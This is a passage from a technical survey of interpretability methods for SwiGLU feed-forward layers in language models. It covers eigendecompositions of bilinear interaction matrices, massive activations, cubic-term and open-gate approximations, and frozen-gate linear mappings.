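The formula uses only one eigenvector out of thousands, yet it comes within about 20% of the actual value in every case, even though the cosines and the values come from different samples of images. It looks much worse for other image tokens. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the closest of these has a median cosine of 0.09, for which the formula predicts about 300, but the layers seem to write only 1 to 13 to the massive coordinate for such tokens. This isn't surprising, because when x has little overlap with s, the other eigenvectors and the closed gates determine the output.

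The same experiments show three ways a spectrum can mislead. One is that Q gives the same output for x and −x, but the real layers produced a huge value for one and almost nothing for the other, so an analyst has to find out which sign occurs.

Sorting eigenvalues by magnitude is also unreliable. In the layers that write the massive values at image tokens, the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude was negative in every model. In the five Qwen models, its magnitude was 1.1 to 2.6 times that of the largest positive eigenvalue, yet the positive one produced the massive values, so someone working from the weights alone would have explained the wrong eigenvector.

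A model may never use a direction with a large eigenvalue. Layer 2 of Qwen3-8B could write 1.85 million to its massive coordinate, 23 times what layer 16 could write. But in the two vision-language models tested, image tokens pointed slightly away from the required direction, and the layer wrote nothing unusual. In Qwen3-4B, ten layers could write more than 5,000. Only one did so at an image token, and the other nine wrote less than 100.

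Ngnawé and colleagues also removed the component along the trigger direction their search had found from the layer's input at every image token. The massive activations disappeared in six of the ten models that had them, and became 45% to 81% less common in the other four. The layer's output at ordinary image tokens hardly changed. Removing a random direction instead left the rate of massive activations the same in all ten models. This is good evidence that the layer uses the eigenvector's direction, though the random control is weak. A random direction has a cosine of about 0.02 with any token, so removing it takes away far less of the input than removing a direction with a cosine of 0.4.

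### Do massive coordinates share an eigenvector?

In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) re-examined the amplifier in four models they trained on 5 billion tokens each: three Llama-style models with 135 million, 1.28 billion and 2.56 billion parameters, and a Qwen3-style model with 1.7 billion. They ran the eigenvector tests only on the 1.28-billion-parameter model, which has 16 layers, a width of 2,048 and 8,192 neurons per layer. They counted a coordinate as massive if it ever exceeded five times the median for its token. Ten coordinates met this threshold, which is much lower than "orders of magnitude", although the largest value in the model was about 2,270.

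For each coordinate and layer, they define the leading eigenpair as the eigenvalue of S_k with the largest absolute value, together with its unit eigenvector s. They don't name the solver that finds s. Given s, the eigenvalue follows from the three weight matrices without building S_k:

λ = Σ_a d_ak (g_a·s)(v_a·s).

A similar shortcut gives the norm as ‖U_k‖² = cᵀ(GGᵀ ⊙ VVᵀ)c, where c is row k of the down matrix. The matrix in brackets is the same for every k, so an analyst can compute it once and then get the norm for any output direction with little further computation.

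Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared the ten massive coordinates with ten others using rank-biserial correlation, which is 1 if every massive coordinate has a larger value than every other coordinate and 0 if neither group tends to be larger. The correlation was 0.78 for the norm of U_k, 0.98 for the size of the leading eigenvalue, and 1.00 for that eigenvalue divided by the norm of S_k. So large eigenvalues and concentrated spectra distinguish the massive coordinates, as Sun and colleagues found.

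The concentration is weaker than in Llama 2 7B. The median ratio of eigenvalue to norm was 0.39, even taking each coordinate's best value over the 16 layers. This is about nine times the 0.044 expected of a random matrix, but the leading eigenvector still accounts for only 15% of the squared norm (0.39²).

The two papers disagree about the shared eigenvector. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that the leading eigenvectors of two massive coordinates had a typical absolute cosine of 0.53, against 0.46 for two other coordinates. They conclude that massive coordinates share no distinctive direction. But they averaged over all 16 layers, while Sun and colleagues looked at the layers that write or remove massive values. An eigenvector shared in only one or two layers could be hidden by that average. The models also differ in size and training, and the papers define "massive" differently, so the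 new result doesn't refute the old one for Llama 2 7B.

In this model, the leading eigenvectors for ordinary output coordinates have an absolute cosine of 0.46, compared with about 0.018 for two random directions in 2,048 dimensions. They are likely this similar because a few neurons with long gate and up rows dominate the matrix for almost any u. If pretrained models are similar, an analyst could find a clear leading eigenvector for each of a hundred different features and be looking at the same few neurons every time.

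They also measured how much of each leading eigenvector lies in the massive coordinates. For the massive outputs, the median share was 3.1% of the squared norm. Ten coordinates out of 2,048 would hold 0.49% of a random direction, so the eigenvectors are somewhat concentrated in the massive coordinates. The rank-biserial correlation with the comparison group was 0.60, meaning that the massive coordinate had the higher share in about 80 of the 100 possible pairs. The 0.49% chance figure may be too low, because the printed definition takes the largest share over 16 layers, although the accompanying text calls it an average. The largest of 16 random shares would typically be about 0.9%.

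Either way, almost 97% of the direction that triggers a massive value lies in other coordinates, so the amplifier doesn't work mainly by feeding a coordinate's own large value back into it. This agrees with the paper's main finding that the gate and up matrices respond unusually weakly to massive coordinates.

### A guarantee for strong directions

In the blog post *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc.*, Guy Dar suggests that methods for bilinear layers could work "as-is" on SwiGLU layers. His argument, in the post's appendix, starts from the factor sigmoid(g_a·x) that separates a SwiGLU neuron from a bilinear one. Dar warns that he has tested none of the ideas in the original post.

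Dar compares a SwiGLU layer with the bilinear layer that has the same weights and gate z. He defines the strength of a direction x in either layer as the size of the layer's output along u divided by ‖x‖². In the bilinear layer, the greatest strength is the largest absolute eigenvalue of Q. He claims that if x is a strong direction in the bilinear layer, then at least one of x and −x is at least half as strong in the SwiGLU layer.

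Dar's proof lets the norm of x grow without limit, so that every sigmoid tends to 0 or 1. The gates that open for x close for −x, and vice versa, so F(x) and F(−x) split the terms of B(x) between them, and at least one of the two must account for at least half of B(x). Dar regrets that the argument requires inputs with far larger norms than real models produce.

It doesn't need them. Shi and Fu's comparison of a layer's outputs at x and −x already gives

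F(x) + F(−x) = B(x)

at any length, including the √n that RMSNorm fixes. The larger of |F(x)| and |F(−x)| is at least |B(x)|/2. Dar also adds a small perturbation to deal with gate rows perpendicular to x, but those neurons contribute zero in any case. The result holds for GELU gates too, but it requires a layer without biases on the gate and up projections, as in Llama.

So the claim is true under weaker conditions than Dar states, but its guarantee is modest. For a neuron whose gate and up rows are both (1, 0), the bilinear output at x₁ = 3 is 9 and the SwiGLU output is 8.57, but at x₁ = −3 the SwiGLU output is only 0.43. The guarantee doesn't identify which sign gives the larger SwiGLU output, and text might produce only inputs with the other sign.

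The SwiGLU layer can still have strong directions that Q misses entirely. Two neurons with opposite gate rows but the same up row and down column cancel in the bilinear layer, so they contribute nothing to Q. In the SwiGLU layer, they add up to z·tanh(z/2) times the up projection, where z is the gate pre-activation of one of the neurons. This is approximately |z| times the up projection when |z| is large.

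The larger gap is that the guarantee covers only inputs that lie exactly along one direction. A token in a language model mixes many directions, and their contributions don't add linearly in a SwiGLU layer because each direction changes the gates applied to the others. Dar's result makes a bilinear eigenvector a reasonable candidate for a strong input, but it doesn't justify using the whole decomposition as it stands.

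### Ordinary features

Massive activations are close to the best possible case for this method. Their output directions are known in advance because they are single coordinates with enormous values, the spectrum has one outlier, and the relevant tokens activate the right gates. Explaining how a Llama layer responds to negation or city names would have none of these advantages.

The limited evidence suggests a harder problem. In Llama 2 7B, the interaction matrices for coordinates without massive activations had no outlying eigenvalue, so a few eigenvectors would summarize them poorly. But single coordinates aren't meaningful features, and better output directions might have simpler matrices. In Pearce and colleagues' bilinear models, the same layer looked complicated or simple depending on how long they had trained the SAE that supplied the directions. A small search found no published equivalent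 of this test for Llama, Qwen or Gemma, with either SAE or word directions.

The nearest work learns its components instead of computing eigenvectors. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split a weight matrix into tens of thousands of rank-one pieces, each with an input direction and an output direction. A sparse code of the residual stream activates about 32 pieces per token. They trained the pieces on 2 billion tokens to reproduce the matrix's output. They applied this method to the down matrix of one Gemma-2-2B layer and the attention output matrix of one Qwen3-8B layer.

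To test whether the pieces were interpretable, they gave a language model four text examples that activated one piece and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time for Gemma-2-2B, while an earlier method for decomposing weights scored 20%, the same as chance. The weights of a pretrained gated model can therefore yield recognisable components. But each decomposition covers a single matrix, which is a linear map, so it contains none of the products between gate and up projections that an interaction matrix describes. The pieces also depend on a lot of text, which eigenvectors were supposed to make unnecessary.

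### Controls for a study of ordinary features

A convincing study would decompose Q for a few hundred SAE features and word directions in a Llama or Gemma model, then report how well the top eigenvectors predict the real layer's output. It would also need controls, because a good score could otherwise have several causes unrelated to the feature.

Random output directions are the most important control because the leading eigenvectors of ordinary coordinates were so similar in the 1.28-billion-parameter model. If random directions in the same layer give the same leading eigenvectors as SAE features, and spectra that are just as concentrated, the decomposition reflects a general property of the layer. When the experimenter tests an eigenvector's effect by removing it from the input, the random direction removed for comparison should account for as much of the input as the eigenvector does.

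Shuffling the weights separates the layer's learned structure from the size of its weights. One shuffle reassigns the entries of c = Dᵀu to different neurons. Each neuron keeps its gate and up rows, but its coefficient no longer matches the chosen output. A leading eigenvector that remains after this shuffle comes from a few large neurons. Another shuffle pairs each gate row with a different neuron's up row, which preserves the length of every row but destroys any learned alignment between the two, including that of the near-parallel rows behind the massive activations.

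The method also needs held-out text. Q comes from the weights, but the experimenter will use text to choose the sign of each eigenvector, the slope of the gate and the number of eigenvectors to keep, and should measure the fit on different text. The score should include tokens with and without the feature, but exclude those with massive activations. To judge meaning, the experimenter can follow Cao and colleagues, who matched their components to features from a separately trained SAE, using a million held-out tokens, and subtracted the score that random pairs received.

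## What can replace the bilinear form where it is too inaccurate?

Where a bilinear form is too inaccurate, an analyst can keep the cubic term of the gate's expansion, use a separate bilinear form for each set of open gates, or hold every gate at the value it takes for one input. Each option restores some of what the linear gate leaves out, but none gives a single matrix per output direction that applies to every input.

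Stacking G, V and Dᵀ into one array and decomposing it might compress the weights, but it wouldn't show how features interact. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* points out that the stack doesn't describe an operation on the input, because the layer's computation doesn't use the index that identifies which matrix an entry came from.

### Keeping the cubic term

The coefficients of the cubic layer, which comes from SiLU's z²/4 term, form a fourth-order tensor with one output index and three input indices. Along an output direction u, the cubic part is

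C(x) = ¼ Σ_a (u·d_a)(g_a·x)²(v_a·x).

Most cubic functions cannot be written as a sum of cubes λ_i(e_i·x)³ with perpendicular directions e_i, which would be the natural counterpart of an eigendecomposition. For a symmetric matrix, the spectral theorem guarantees the corresponding sum of squares, and the directions are unique (up to sign) if all the eigenvalues differ. A symmetric matrix of width n has n(n + 1)/2 free entries, exactly the number needed to specify n eigenvalues and n perpendicular directions. A symmetric cubic tensor has n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 free entries. For n = 4,096, the tensor has 11.5 billion free entries, but specifying the eigenvalues and directions still takes only 8.4 million numbers.

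Even a single neuron can lack a perpendicular decomposition. If g = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the cubic term is proportional to x₁²x₂, which takes at least three cubes according to *CP-MLPs*. One way to write it, for any non-zero t, is

x₁²x₂ = [(x₁ + t x₂)³ − (x₁ − t x₂)³]/(6t) − (t²/3)x₂³.

Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular. Also, since t is arbitrary, infinitely many sets of directions are equally exact, so we shouldn't interpret any one set as the features the neuron uses.

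Dropping small terms is also riskier than it is for matrices. As t shrinks, the last cube becomes negligible, so the other two can come arbitrarily close to x₁²x₂, but their coefficients grow without limit and their directions merge. There is no best approximation with two cubes, and a program searching for one could return two very large terms that almost cancel.

Fixing one input direction brings back a matrix. Choose a feature f and put it into one of the three input slots:

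M_f = (1/12) Σ_a (u·d_a)[(g_a·f)(g_a v_aᵀ + v_a g_aᵀ) + (v_a·f) g_a g_aᵀ].

M_f is symmetric, so it can be diagonalised. If f is present with strength s, the part of the output that is quadratic in the other features has the matrix Q + 3sM_f, where Q is the interaction matrix for the gate z/2. M_f therefore describes how f changes the interactions among the other features. This agrees with the second-derivative matrix that Shi and Fu derive for the exact layer, which initially changes at the rate 6M_f as x moves from 0 along f.

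In the earlier example, the cubic term let f₃ reverse the joint effect of f₁ and f₂. When f₁ and f₂ both have strength 1, the reversal happens once the strength of f₃ exceeds 0.5 in the cubic approximation and about 0.61 in the exact SiLU neuron.

Fixing two input features leaves a vector, and its inner product with a third feature measures how strongly the three act together. *PolySAE* (2026) reads three-way interactions this way from a sparse autoencoder whose decoder multiplies features together. It takes pairs of features that interact strongly but rarely occur together, finds text where both are active, and ranks the other features active there. The paper reports that the top-ranked third feature consistently refined the pair's meaning. However, its decoder was trained to represent products of features, so the cubic terms of a SwiGLU layer may be much harder to interpret.

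None of this requires storing the cubic tensor, because every M_f can be computed from G, V and D. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* similarly avoids large tensors in deep polynomial networks by storing the network's tensor as a tree of small shared tensors. The number of matrices is a harder problem. With 2,048 input features and 2,048 output features, there are about 4 million matrices, so an analyst needs a way to choose which ones to diagonalise.

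### Fixing which gates are open

For a ReLU layer, the interaction matrix that *CP-MLPs* gives for each pattern of open and closed gates is

Q_μ = Σ_a μ_a (u·d_a) S_a,

where μ_a is 1 if gate a is open and 0 if it is closed, and S_a is the neuron's symmetric matrix from the bilinear case.

To adapt this to SiLU, treat the gate as a ReLU, with slope 1 for positive gate inputs and slope 0 for negative ones.

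The two neurons used earlier to illustrate unequal slopes output SiLU(x₁)·x₁ and SiLU(x₂)·x₁. Their eigenvectors depend on which gates are open:

| Open gates | Q_μ | Leading eigenvector | Test input | Exact output | Output from Q_μ | Output with gate z/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | [[1, ½], [½, 0]] | 22.5° | (5, 5) | 49.7 | 50 | 25 |
| First only | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | 0° | (5, −5) | 24.7 | 25 | 0 |
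| Second only | [[0, ½], [½, 0]] | 45° and −45° (tied) | (−5, 5) | −24.7 | −25 | 0 |
| Neither | [[0, 0], [0, 0]] | none | (−5, −5) | 0.3 | 0 | 25 |

The matrices for a pattern and its opposite always add up to the interaction matrix for the gate z, so the gate z/2 gives their average. When most gates are far from zero, the eigenvectors of this average matrix describe a mixture of two layers that never act on the same input.

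Which approximation is more accurate depends on the size of the gate input. A slope of 0 or 1 beats a slope of ½ when |z| is above ln 3, or about 1.1. The quadratic gate z/2 + z²/4, which gives the cubic layer, beats ReLU when |z| is below 2 and loses to it above 2. (The two curves meet exactly at z = 2 and z = −2.)

The next table applies this to the earlier Gaussian baseline, where gate inputs average zero and the up projection is independent of them. It shows the share of the activation's mean square that each gate keeps. The fitted quadratic minimizes squared error, with a separate constant and z² coefficient for each spread of the gate inputs.

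| Spread of gate inputs | z/2 | z/2 + z²/4 | Fitted quadratic | Slope 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 87% | over 99% | over 99% | 64% |
| σ = 1 | 70% | 96% | over 99% | 88% |
| σ = 2 | 57% | 52% | 98% | 98% |

In this idealised case, the fitted quadratic is about as accurate as the best alternative, or more accurate, at every spread. But it needs gate-input statistics and produces a cubic tensor, while the open-gate approximation keeps matrices and their eigenvectors. Real gate inputs may also have heavier tails than a Gaussian, which would hurt the quadratic more.

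The open-gate approximation has too many patterns to study one by one. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 gates per layer, so nearly every token probably has its own pattern. An analyst could group tokens with similar patterns, giving more weight to the gates that matter most for the chosen output. Replacing μ_a with the fraction of a group's tokens for which gate a is open then gives each group one symmetric matrix. If the groups share their leading eigenvectors, a single explanation may cover them all. Otherwise, the eigenvectors of a single Q for the whole layer would be misleading.

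Such groups would have to be based on the gates, since the same word can open different gates in different contexts. Balogh tried to list in advance which tokens could skip the full feed-forward computation in ungated models, but the lists didn't carry over from one body of text to another. Polynomials also fit his clusters of GPT-2 tokens poorly, which is another reason for caution, though he didn't cluster tokens by which neurons were open.

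Closing gates doesn't necessarily make a matrix simpler either. In Llama-3-8B, the matrix could still have full rank with as few as 2,048 gates open. A brief search found no published study that groups tokens by gate pattern in a pretrained SwiGLU model and diagonalises the resulting matrices.

### Freezing the gates at one input

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, James Golden freezes the gates, which makes a single feed-forward layer linear. He freezes the other nonlinear parts of the model in the same way. He writes each operation as A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x, and fixes A at its value for one particular text. RMSNorm then divides by a constant, and attention takes a weighted average with fixed weights.

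To do this, Golden uses PyTorch's detach operation, which tells the software to treat a number as a constant when it computes derivatives. The model's output doesn't change. The derivatives with respect to the token embeddings form what he calls the detached Jacobian, with one matrix J⁺_i for each input token i. Together they reproduce the final vector from which the model predicts the next token:

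y* = Σ_i J⁺_i x_i.

The ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce y*, because multiplying a Jacobian by the input returns a function's value only under special conditions, such as when scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. Freezing only the sigmoid in a SwiGLU layer therefore isn't enough, since the remaining function is quadratic and its Jacobian times x is twice the output. Golden's *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), an earlier version of the work, gives a formula that freezes the whole gate value and lets only the up projection vary.

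At double precision, the relative error of the reconstruction was below 10⁻¹³ in Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The earlier version, which includes a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ at single precision and 10⁻³ at half precision. The errors shrink as precision increases because they come from rounding. Since the mapping is algebraically exact, the small errors confirm that the code is right but are not evidence that the models are simple.

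The singular vectors are more informative. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The main output directions of its matrices corresponded to possible next words, including "most" and "first", and the main input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated words. A few directions accounted for most of each matrix. Golden measured this concentration by stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, where 1 is the minimum. He concludes that these models work in extremely low-dimensional subspaces.

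Golden also mixed a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" into a model's middle layers while the model processed other text. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrices capture something the model can use, but he presents only three examples, one per model, and calls them pilot results.

Many matrices are exact at the same input, which makes any one of them hard to interpret. For example, the neuron SiLU(x₁)·x₂ outputs 5.72 at x = (3, 2). Freezing the gate leaves 2.86x₂, which suggests that the neuron depends only on x₂, while freezing the sigmoid and the up projection leaves 1.91x₁, which suggests that it depends only on x₁. Both are exact at (3, 2), but neither shows that the neuron multiplies the two coordinates. Golden's method always freezes the gate, so its singular vectors show what the up projections respond to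 but not how the gate values arise. If a layer detects negation with its gates and sentiment with its up projections, the detached Jacobian would show only the sentiment.

The frozen mapping is also unreliable at other inputs. At (−3, 2), the frozen gate still gives 5.72, while the true output is −0.28. Golden acknowledges that the matrices change drastically a short distance away, but argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens. To see what would happen if another word replaced "Marin", an analyst still has to rerun the model and compute new matrices, which takes about ten seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B.

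A bilinear form, by contrast, applies to every input to a layer and makes the products between features explicit, but its output may be wrong at any particular input. It is therefore more useful for finding a rule that holds across many texts, while the frozen mapping is more useful for examining one surprising prediction. The table compares the four options for a single layer.

| Form | Where it is exact for SiLU | Data needed | Possible decomposition |
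|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, gate z/2 | Only where all gate inputs are zero, apart from chance cancellation | None | Eigenvectors, one matrix per output direction |
| Bilinear plus cubic term | As above, but more accurate near zero | None, or gate-input statistics for a fitted version | Eigenvectors, one matrix per output direction and fixed input feature |
| Fixed set of open gates | Nowhere in general, but close when gate inputs are large (exact for ReLU) | A forward pass to find each token's pattern | Eigenvectors, one matrix per output direction and pattern |
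| Frozen gate values | At one input | A forward pass for each input | Singular vectors of a linear map, without feature interactions |
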